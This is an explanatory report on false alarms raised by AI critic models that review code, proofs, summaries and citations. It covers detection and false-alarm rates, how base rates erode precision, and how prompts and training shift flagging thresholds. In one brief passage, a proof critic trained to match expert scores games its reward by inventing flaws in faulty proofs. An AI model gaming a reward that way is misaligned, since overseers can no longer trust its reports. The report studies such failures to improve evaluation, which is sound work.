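# False alarms from AI self-critics and the cost of spurious error flags

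## What an AI critic does and what counts as a false alarm

An AI critic is a language model whose task is to judge a piece of work and report its errors. The work may be a program, a mathematical proof, a summary or a chatbot's reply to a pupil. Its author may be a person, another model or the critic itself. A critic that judges its own work is a self-critic. Each report that something is wrong is a flag, and a flag on correct work is a false alarm.

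*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete exchange in which a false alarm leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, a school word problem about how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they cost $5.00 for four. The model first answered correctly that two yogurts cost $2.50, so 30 days' worth cost $75. The researchers then sent a standard instruction to review the answer and find problems with it. GPT-3.5 wrote that the solution was mistaken because yogurts come in packs of four, so Terry has to buy one pack every two days. This is true about the packs but doesn't change the total, since $5.00 every two days is still $2.50 a day. But the review then multiplied $2.50 by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30, the number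 of days, and got $37.50. When the researchers asked for an improved answer, the model repeated the faulty calculation and again gave $37.50.

The objection is plausible partly because it opens with a correct remark. Nothing outside the model had suggested an error. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. The instruction's wording presupposes that there are problems to find, which may have pushed GPT-3.5 towards finding one. After the same instruction, though, GPT-3.5 corrected a wrong answer about the cost of gift bags and left a right answer about flocks of sheep unchanged.

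### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A check has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the item contains an error and whether the critic flags it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured all four. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python exercises, and asked several models whether each program met its written requirement. The counts below are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when it had to answer only yes or no.

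| | Critic flags the item | Critic passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Item contains an error** | Real error flagged: 160 | Miss: 4 |
| **Item is correct** | False alarm: 43 | Correct work passed: 121 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the critic flags, here 43 out of 164, or 26%. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that it flags, here 160 out of 164, or 98%; the other 2% are misses. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all checked items that contain an error. Jin and Chen fixed the base rate at 50% by pairing the programs. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. If every flag on a buggy program named the actual bug, GPT-4o's precision was 160 out of 203, or 79%. It would be far lower in a collection where bugs are rare.

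A critic can have a high false-alarm rate for two different reasons. It may need very little evidence of error before it flags, which is to say that its threshold is low. Or it may be poor at telling faulty work from correct work whatever its threshold, which is a matter of discrimination. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, puts a number on each. Let *z* convert a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination is then

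d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

and the threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

For the counts above, d′ is about 2.6 and c is about −0.67, where a negative c means the critic leans towards flagging. The distinction matters because lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. When Jin and Chen also required GPT-4o to explain its verdict and repair the code, its misses on HumanEval fell from 4 to 0 and its false alarms rose from 43 to 120.

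### Where the line is hard to draw

The table relies on two assumptions that do not always hold: somebody knows which items are correct, and each item either has an error or does not.

A critic can be right that a piece of work is faulty and wrong about why. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a critic of mathematical proofs. They had rewarded the critic for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws. In the table such a case counts as a real error flagged, though it sends the reader to the wrong line of the proof. Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported errors exist. Since a false alarm is a flag on correct work, invented flaws in faulty work do not raise the false-alarm rate, but they do lower precision if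 whoever does the counting checks the flags as well as the verdicts.

A critic's objection can also be true but trivial. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had human raters look for both hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, sort reported errors into not real, minor and substantial, and reject a proof only for substantial ones. They add that the boundary depends on the task, since a slip that mathematicians accept in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in a production system. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, describes a borderline case. The critic rejected a valid proof for not stating that a certain group was linear. Specialists in that field assume this by convention, but the general definition does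 not guarantee it. The critic rejected three of the 11 valid proofs in the test, and Sun traces all three rejections to unstated conventions of this sort. They count as false alarms because experts judged the proofs valid, although a student reading one of these proofs might have been glad of the question.

A correct flag can be counted as a false alarm when the answer key is wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* also reports that critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few programs that passed their tests but were wrong, so the model was right to reject them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) put the share of HumanEval solutions with wrong references at 11%. Some of GPT-4o's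 43 false alarms may therefore have identified real errors, though hardly most of them.

Outside the laboratory, there are often no known correct answers to check a critic against. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which critics send code back for changes. It reports a miss rate of 7.9% over 522 sessions but no false-alarm rate, because nobody could establish afterwards whether the code had been correct before the critics asked for changes. The paper suggests that the problem corrects itself, because a critic that wrongly rejects good work will approve it after further attempts. But the version it approves may be worse than the one it rejected; in the yogurt problem, the model settled on the worse answer.

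### Conflicting names for the same mistake

Readers need to check the definitions before comparing error rates across papers, because researchers use the same names for opposite mistakes. The confusion comes from the word "positive". In medicine, a positive test finds the disease, and researchers who treat a critic as an error detector follow that usage. For them, a "false positive" is a flag on acceptable output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way, as does *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a test of models that check software requirements, which also uses "false flags" and "Type I errors".

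Other researchers see the critic's job as approving answers, so they count a valid answer as a positive. Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code a "false negative", and Nie and colleagues use the term the same way for valid proofs. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a "false positive" is a reward for a wrong answer. They cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on a set of competition problems, which in this report's terms means a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and no misses.

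Even researchers who check proofs use "false positive" in opposite senses. Sun's safeguards against "false positives" are meant to prevent the rejection of valid proofs, while Shao and colleagues complain of high "false-positive rates" in models that accept invalid ones. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in a third sense, for a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. "False alarm" avoids this ambiguity, and some researchers already prefer it. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed questions, reports a "false-alarm rate" on the sound ones.

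### Where critics work and what a false alarm can damage

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries, including the models' own, and to use the criticism to revise them. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) requires no special training. One model drafts, comments on its draft and rewrites it, repeating the process until a stopping rule applies. This self-critic mostly erred by failing to flag mistakes, since on mathematics problems ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good" 94% of the time.

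*Turing Agent* (2026) describes mathematical agents as increasingly built around loops of proof, critique and revision. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called Danus, in which several workers prove small facts in parallel and a critic reviews each fact before it enters a shared store. One run of about five days accumulated 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499.

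A single model can also check its own work. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they may question a step and go back over it. This checking doesn't always appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in such working and found that models could still reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Counting the written objections will therefore miss some of the checking, and perhaps some false alarms.

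Other critics are separate reviewers whose findings go to people. McAleese and colleagues trained one, CriticGPT, to comment on code for the human raters who assess ChatGPT's answers. Nie and colleagues built a referee for proofs and gave it 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints. It found mistakes in every one that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Rohlfs and colleagues run critics over the output of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, to find failures that warrant changing the product.

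Developers also use critics as graders in training. Shao and colleagues use their critic's scores to train their proof-writing model, so a false alarm penalises the model for a sound proof.

A false alarm does its most direct damage when it causes a right-to-wrong change, in which a revision replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one, as happened to Terry's $75. It can also damage the reasoning that comes after it, because a model tends to build on what it has already written. GPT-3.5's revision, for example, copied the bad multiplication from the review without checking it.

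Somebody has to look into a flag even if nobody changes the work. Over six months the MagicSchool critics made 2.5 million evaluations and raised 140,000 flags, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. Some of those unconfirmed flags may have been right, since the second model can miss things too, but Rohlfs and colleagues describe false alarms as swamping the few analysts who had to read them. Once, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind a critic cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the staff had to take time to establish that the drop came from a change in the measurement rather than the product.

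False alarms can also cause harm whether or not readers trust the critic. McAleese and colleagues warn that people who believe an invented bug may make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. After seeing too many invented bugs, people may start to ignore warnings or delay responding to them, including warnings about real errors. This tendency is known as alarm fatigue.

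## Why most flags are false when errors are rare

In Jin and Chen's test of code reviewers, where half of the programs were buggy, 79% of the programs GPT-4o flagged were buggy. If only one program in 50 were buggy, and GPT-4o kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, that share would drop to 7%. The drop would occur because GPT-4o flags about a quarter of correct programs, and many more of the programs it reviewed would be correct.

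### Precision and the base rate

Let *p* be the base rate, D the critic's detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. Among N items, the critic then raises *p*·D·N flags on faulty ones and (1 − *p*)·F·N flags on correct ones, which gives:

precision = *p*·D / (*p*·D + (1 − *p*)·F).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic explains why, in medical screening, most people who test positive for a rare disease may not have it.

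The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is right equal *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by D/F, and only D/F depends on the critic. At a base rate of 2%, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so a critic must flag faulty items at 49 times the rate it flags correct ones for even half of its flags to be right. If it catches 90% of errors, it can flag no more than 1.8% of correct items.

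If a critic stays the same while the model it checks improves, its precision falls. Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong answers (D) and 15% of correct ones (F). When the model gets 30% of its answers wrong, 1,000 answers produce 270 true flags and 105 false ones. At 10% wrong, they produce 90 true flags and 135 false ones, and at 1%, nine true flags and about 149 false ones. However good the model becomes, the total never drops below 150 flags per 1,000 answers, because the critic still flags 15% of the correct ones.

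D and F may themselves change as the model improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared HumanEval's original tests with a stricter set on programs by 17 models, using the stricter set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. These were fixed tests rather than AI critics, but if a critic's detection rate falls similarly and its false-alarm rate doesn't, precision will drop faster than the base rate alone implies.

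Iyengar's results for models that score answers are less discouraging. Under 16 of 19 scoring models, a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often, but the difference disappeared once the cut-off let through the same share of each model's correct answers. The stronger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. With a fixed cut-off, both D and F would then fall, and precision could rise or fall.

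### A worked example from citation checking

Scientific conferences have begun to screen submissions for references that a language model invented. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that might do this screening. They assembled 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 were genuine, mostly for papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. They made most of the bad entries by altering real ones, for instance by swapping the author list or changing a word or two of the title. Language models invented others, and 108 came from published papers. Twelve language models judged entries from memory, using the same prompt. The main results cover 1,119 entries, 606 of them bad.

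The table gives the detection and false-alarm rates that Kim and colleagues measured for three of the models. The other columns follow from those two. Discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) are calculated by assuming that the critic's evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for good and bad citations.

| Critic | D | F | d′ | c | Precision at 50% base rate | Precision at 2% base rate |
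|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.34 | −0.15 | 85% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.82 | −0.94 | 56% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 1.58 | 0.85 | 90% | 16.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch almost the same share of bad citations. Given 1,000 citations of which 20 are bad, each would flag 18 of the bad ones, but Opus would also flag 151 good citations and DeepSeek 688. DeepSeek's detection rate is high largely because its threshold is low enough to flag most citations, good or bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse than Opus at telling good citations from bad, but its threshold is so strict that its flags are more often right. The strict threshold also makes it miss more than half of the bad citations.

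A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee high precision. The simplest tool in the study only checked whether an entry's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, led anywhere. It had the lowest false-alarm rate of the ranked tools, 4.3%, but caught only 21.8% of bad citations. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 9.4%, lower than that of Opus.

Kim and colleagues assume that a large conference receives 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. At a 2% base rate, Opus would raise about 84,500 flags, and about 9,100 of them would be right. Even 2% is probably too high. An audit by the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or about 1% of papers, and each paper has dozens of references. At a base rate of 0.5%, Opus's precision would be 2.9%.

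### When a flag is worth raising

A flag with a 10% chance of being right can still be worth reading, just as a smoke alarm that mostly detects toast can be worth having. It depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *q* be the probability that an item contains an error, given the critic's evidence and the base rate. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)·C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost of *q*·C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

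*q* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing an error does as much harm as a false alarm, the critic should flag only what is more likely than not to be wrong. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the critic should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. At a 2% base rate, Opus's flags are worth acting on, on average, if missing a bad citation does at least about eight times as much harm as looking into a good one. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a miss must do at least about 38 times as much harm.

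The right threshold rises as errors get rarer. If a false alarm and a missed error are equally bad, a critic facing a 50% base rate should flag whenever the evidence favours an error. At a 2% base rate, it should flag only when the evidence favours an error by more than 49 to 1. On the normal-curve assumption, Opus's best threshold would then be a c of about 1.67, where it would flag 0.2% of good citations and catch 31% of bad ones. To catch more bad citations without flagging more good ones, it would have to get better at telling them apart.

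A critic's stated confidence needs the same correction for the base rate. Kim and colleagues found that Opus's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a collection in which 54% of the citations were bad. If a flag with 90% confidence has a 90% chance of being correct in that collection, a similar flag would have about a 13% chance where only 2% of citations are bad. Adjusting the confidence cut-off afterwards may not help much, because most of the models gave only a few distinct confidence values.

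The choice of checker also depends on how much time people have for checking. Kim and colleagues recommend one with a low false-alarm rate when there are few reviewers and false alarms take little effort to dismiss. They recommend one with a high detection rate when an invented citation in print would do serious harm, or when people will sift the flags anyway.

### Database lookups and unfamiliar papers

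Letting the critic look things up can raise both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool that searches several bibliographic databases, with up to five calls per entry. Its detection rate rose from 78.1% to 99.0%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. Its discrimination (d′) improved from 1.92 to 2.50, but its threshold for flagging an entry fell so far that precision at a 2% base rate would drop from 11.2% to 4.5%. Direct access to the databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7% and its false-alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%, which leaves its precision at 4.0% for the same base rate.

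The false alarms arose because the models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, although no single database covers everything. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the language models with mechanical rules applied to searches of three databases. Flagging an entry when any one of the three lacked it gave false alarms on 72.9% of good citations. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut this to 4.9%, but detection of bad citations fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, since a real title with the wrong authors still turns up in a search. The first rule also produces false alarms when a database is offline, because every search of that database then returns no match. Kim and colleagues did better with a cascade, in which a rule-based checker settles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model.

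Incomplete records cause more false alarms for some authors than for others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false-alarm rate was 44% for papers at the ICML conference and 9% for papers at CVPR. None of the genuine ICML entries had a DOI, and all of the CVPR entries did. A critic's F is an average over the items in the test, so it can be very different for a collection with a different mix.

Recent papers caused even more false alarms. A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and many models treated unfamiliar papers as invented. On 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, eight of the 12 models had false-alarm rates between 60% and 89%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 14.6% on the older papers and 76.3% on these. Detection rates also rose in most cases, but only because the models were flagging nearly everything. Every model in the test flagged about 95% or more of the genuine biomedical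 papers from 2026, and in 89% of these false alarms the model's stated reason was that the date was in the future.

A later training cutoff reduces false flags but doesn't eliminate them. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 99.3% of the genuine papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose data runs to August 2025, flagged 56.8% of them. It also flagged 28% of the papers from 2024, which its training data should have covered.

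Claude Opus 4.7 kept its false-alarm rate at about 7% on both the older and the newer papers in the run that compared them. It may have seen some of the newer papers in training, so the researchers gave it only titles and years and asked it to name the authors. It accepted 84% of the genuine papers whose authors it could not name, so memory explains only part of its low false-alarm rate. GPT-5.1 could not name any of these papers' authors and flagged 92% of the papers. Opus 4.7's result shows that a critic doesn't have to flag an item just because it is unfamiliar.

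### What counts as a hallucinated citation

All these rates depend on what counts as a bad entry, and conferences haven't agreed on a definition. Four of the 14 kinds of bad entry in *HALLMARK* cite a real work but describe it wrongly: they name the wrong conference, present a preprint as a published paper, cut the author list short, or give a preprint both a wrong venue and a wrong year. These four kinds make up about 26% of the bad entries. Somebody looking for invented references might count flags on them as false alarms, though a copy editor would want to know about all of them.

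Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers and combinations of checkers to see how much this mattered. Leaving the four kinds out changed the rank of 12 of the 20. Counting flags on them as false alarms changed the rank of 16 and put a different checker first. A cascade had ranked first under the original scoring, partly because it flagged almost every misdescribed work.

Official guidance is split in the same way. Under the ICML 2026 instructions, a reference counts as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. The organisers of ICLR 2026 also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", while ACL 2026 made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them. For the same checker and papers, adopting the narrow definition lowers the base rate and raises the false-alarm rate, and both changes reduce precision.

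### How tests flatter critics

In a balanced test, half of the items contain an error, so the precision formula reduces to D/(D + F). This is at least 50% for any critic that flags faulty items at least as often as correct ones. A critic that flips a coin scores 50%. Balanced tests are good for measuring D and F because they include plenty of both kinds of item, but their precision figures apply only where half of the work is wrong.

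In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model, also called Euston, to judge whether mathematical statements are true. They used 3,026 pairs, each containing a statement from a research paper and a corrupted version of it. On a test of 200 true and 200 false statements, training raised the model's accuracy from 29.5% to 63.75%. About half of that gain came from reaching a verdict at all, since the untrained model often ran out of space first. The trained model called 79% of the false statements false, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones. Cheng and colleagues estimate that if about 1% of statements were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's "this is false" flags would be right. Flagging statements at random would be right about 1% of the time.

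Tests with no correct items overstate a critic's ability even more. The benchmark that Euston's developers set out to improve on contains only corrupted statements, and Euston's score rose from 40.4% to 86.9% when the task was to disprove them. A model that called every statement false would score 100%, so Cheng and colleagues discount the result.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide false alarms when correct items are in the minority. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) asked five models to explain 90 database queries about films and flag any errors. They had planted faults in 75 of the queries, such as an actor who "eats" a film instead of acting in it, and left the other 15 correct.

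| Critic | Faulty queries flagged (of 75) | Correct queries flagged (of 15) | Accuracy over all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 51 | 7 (47%) | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 | 5 (33%) | 82% |
| o1-preview | 66 | 1 (7%) | 89% |
| o3-mini | 58 | 0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, online version | 67 | 0 | 91% |

Pusch and colleagues reported the two rates separately. The last column combines them, and there Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which flagged a third of the correct queries, scores slightly higher than o3-mini, which flagged none. A critic that flagged every query would score 83%, higher than both.

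The test is too small to establish which models raise fewer false alarms. None of the differences between models was statistically significant, and for a model with no false alarms in 15 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 20%. If only 2% of items had errors, the online DeepSeek model's precision would be 100% with a false-alarm rate of zero, but about 8% with a rate of 20%. A tester would need to see a critic pass roughly 160 correct items without flagging any to be confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1.8%, the level at which half of its flags might be right.

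The other common summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It ignores correct items that the critic passes, so it gives a critic little credit for leaving them unflagged. On the main *HALLMARK* collection, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an F1 of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.63, although DeepSeek flags 70% of good citations and Gemini 5%. Flagging every entry would score 0.70. F1 can also rise when precision at a low base rate falls. Between May and September 2026, the service behind Claude Opus 4.7 changed, while the model name and prompt stayed the same. The model's detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 15.4%, mostly because its threshold for flagging fell. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but precision at a 2% base rate would have fallen from 17.6% to 10.7%.

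Any score built on precision also depends on the base rate, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. Reporting D and F separately avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor courses of action for unethical behaviour, also calculates precision at a base rate that its developers consider realistic.

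### ProcessBench and its correct solutions

A false-alarm rate is only as trustworthy as the evidence that the items labelled correct are correct. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this unusually carefully in *ProcessBench*, and later tests of critics have drawn on its correct solutions. The benchmark contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions. Another model then divided them into steps of similar size, because some models had written many fragments and others a few long paragraphs.

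Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution, with a reference answer available, and marked the earliest step that contained an error, if there was one. Three experts reviewed each solution at first, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. A critic taking the test must also name the first faulty step or report that every step is correct.

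Zheng and colleagues started with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, but the experts found errors in many solutions that reached the right answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step in the primary-school set and 51.8% did in Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Overall, 1,179 solutions were correct throughout and 2,221 were not. Only 241 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions were correct throughout, so false-alarm rates on the hardest problems are based on a fairly small share of that set.

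The benchmark's main score is also called F1, but it is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A critic that flags everything scores zero, which is an improvement on ordinary F1. The score can still hide a high false-alarm rate. A critic that locates 90% of the errors and flags 40% of the correct solutions scores 0.72, the same as one that locates 60% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct solutions.

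Expert labels matter most on the hard problems. Of 500 Omni-MATH solutions with the right final answer, 259 are flawed. A tester who assumed they were all correct would record a false alarm each time a critic rightly objected to a flawed one. ProcessBench avoids that mistake, but it discards solutions on which experts disagreed, so it probably also leaves out many of the borderline cases in which a critic is most likely to raise a doubtful flag.

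## Why critics find fault with correct work

A critic's false-alarm rate can vary widely on the same work. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's rate nearly tripled when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its verdicts and repair the code as well as judge it. Earlier exchanges in a conversation and the rewards developers use in training can also change the rate. Some critics flag work merely because it is unfamiliar, as many did with papers published after their training data ended.

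### Being asked to explain and repair

Jin and Chen used more than 700 tasks from three collections of short Python programs: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models judged a correct and a buggy program for each task without running them. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation. With the longest, a model that answered no also had to say what was wrong, pointing to particular lines or conditions, and then fix the code.

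The table shows the results for HumanEval, with the paper's "FNR" given as the false-alarm rate and its "FPR" as the miss rate.

| Critic | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation | False alarms, with explanation and repair | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
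| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

On MBPP, the longest prompt raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from 35.9% to 87.9%, Claude's from 58.5% to 62.3% and Gemini's from 34.7% to 39.6%. GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy MBPP programs when asked only for a verdict and none with the longest prompt. But its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more for each extra bug it caught. On HumanEval, it raised about 19 more false alarms for each extra bug.

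The longer prompt seems to have lowered Claude's threshold for flagging errors without improving its ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. On MBPP, its d′ (discrimination) is 1.29 with either prompt, while its c (threshold) falls from −0.86 to −0.96. Neither measure can be calculated for GPT-4o, because a detection rate of 100% has no finite z-score.

Asking for a repair raised false alarms more consistently than asking for an explanation. Adding only the explanation lowered Mistral's false-alarm rate on all three collections and Gemini's on two. Adding the repair as well raised the rate on all three collections for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting more than 85% of the correct programs. Gemini's rise may have been chance, though. When Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt for a later experiment, Gemini's false-alarm rate on HumanEval was 25.0%, about the same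 as when it was asked only for a verdict. Claude's was 46.0%, ten points higher than in the first run. GPT-4o's barely changed, at 70.7%, so its large increase is the most reliable of these results.

The instructions in the two longer prompts must have changed GPT-4o's verdicts. Writing explanations could not have done so, because both prompts asked for the verdict first. The longest prompt describes what to do after a "no" and requires nothing after a "yes", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. Jin and Chen also point out that a request for explanations and fixes can imply a different standard, such as good programming practice, even if the task only requires code that works.

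### An earlier audit in the same conversation

Jin and Chen's prompts differed both in what they implied about the code and in the form of answer they required. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, avoided this problem by keeping the request identical and changing only what came before it. They used 465 of the ProcessBench solutions that experts had judged correct throughout.

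In some runs, the request followed an exchange about a different problem, in which the same model had checked a solution and then written a corrected version. In others, it followed an exchange of the same length in which the model had only paraphrased a problem. Each model judged each solution eight times, because a small change in how often the model flagged a solution could be missed with a single judgement. The researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the request.

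The table gives the results for the main wording. The change is the difference between the results with an audit and repair beforehand and the results with the restated problem.

| Critic | False-alarm rate with nothing beforehand | Change after an audit and repair | False-alarm rate with reasoning on, nothing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points | 5.9% |
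| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points | not tested |

When an audit and repair came first, the false-alarm rate fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. To test whether judgement had improved, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran the test on 929 faulty solutions. With the main wording, detection rates fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points compared with having nothing beforehand, while false-alarm rates fell by 2.8 to 6.5. The threshold for flagging rose in all 15 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in 13. The change in discrimination, the ability to tell correct from faulty work, was not significant in any. However, estimated discrimination rose in 13 of the 15, and the test was only half as sensitive to changes in discrimination as to changes in the threshold, so the models may have become slightly better at telling correct from faulty work.

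The models weren't simply copying the tone of the earlier exchange, since an earlier audit that found an error should then have made them flag more. For Ministral, such an audit lowered the false-alarm rate by a further 5.6 points compared with an ordinary audit, and the difference was significant with all five wordings. The two Qwen models did not show this effect consistently. The test was also a poor one for the 27B model, because 37 of its 50 "repairs" of faulty solutions still ended by declaring the solution correct. Different parts of the exchange mattered for different models, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not propose a single mechanism.

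Mazaheri and Mazaheri did not find the effect in either Gemma 4 model they tried. An earlier audit made no clear difference to the 26B model's false-alarm rate and raised the 31B model's by 1.6 points. They had already excluded both models from the main analysis because neither changed its flagging much even when explicitly told to be strict or lenient. Their result therefore applies to critics whose thresholds are easy to move, and they tested only openly available models on mathematics.

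Direct instructions had a larger effect on some of the other models. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by 13.9 points when the researchers told it that subtle errors were very rare and that reviewers were criticised more for false alarms than for misses. Telling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to be strict raised its rate by 12.3 points.

Telling a model that it would have to make a repair had a different effect from having it make one first. Qwen3.6-27B flagged about three percentage points more of the correct solutions when told it would have to repair a solution only if it reported an error than when told it would have to repair it regardless. If the model had been avoiding work, it would have flagged fewer. Jin and Chen's longest prompt also required a repair only after a "no", which may partly explain why it produced so many false alarms.

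Letting the two Qwen models reason before answering lowered their false-alarm rates to about 6%, a much larger drop than an earlier audit achieved, but they wrote roughly 18 times as much text. The earlier audit and repair then lowered the rates by a further 1.1 to 1.3 points, about the same proportion as before, again with no sign of better discrimination.

The three models also had very different baselines. The published rates give Qwen3.6-27B a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of −0.2, and Ministral a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −1.2. Ministral flagged more than two-thirds of the correct solutions both because it was worse at recognising errors and because it needed much less evidence before reporting one.

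### What training rewards

A critic's threshold for flagging an error comes partly from its training. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as they would in a code review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings to predict how highly people would rate a critique, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the model scored highly.

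Most of the programs in CriticGPT's training data contained a planted bug, so a critic that always reported a fault would usually have been right that one existed. This could have taught CriticGPT to flag almost everything. However, the contractors had instructions to favour accurate, concise critiques and to mark down nitpicks. The finished critic invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but still many more than human reviewers. Without an additional search step, it was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT because its critiques were more cautious.

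Critic models that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more bugs, and a critique that made more claims was more likely to mention the real bug. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable with a search procedure that repeatedly makes the critic quote another passage of the program and comment on what is wrong with it. The procedure produces 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more spurious ones. The researchers could not say which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required collecting a separate set of training data for each one.

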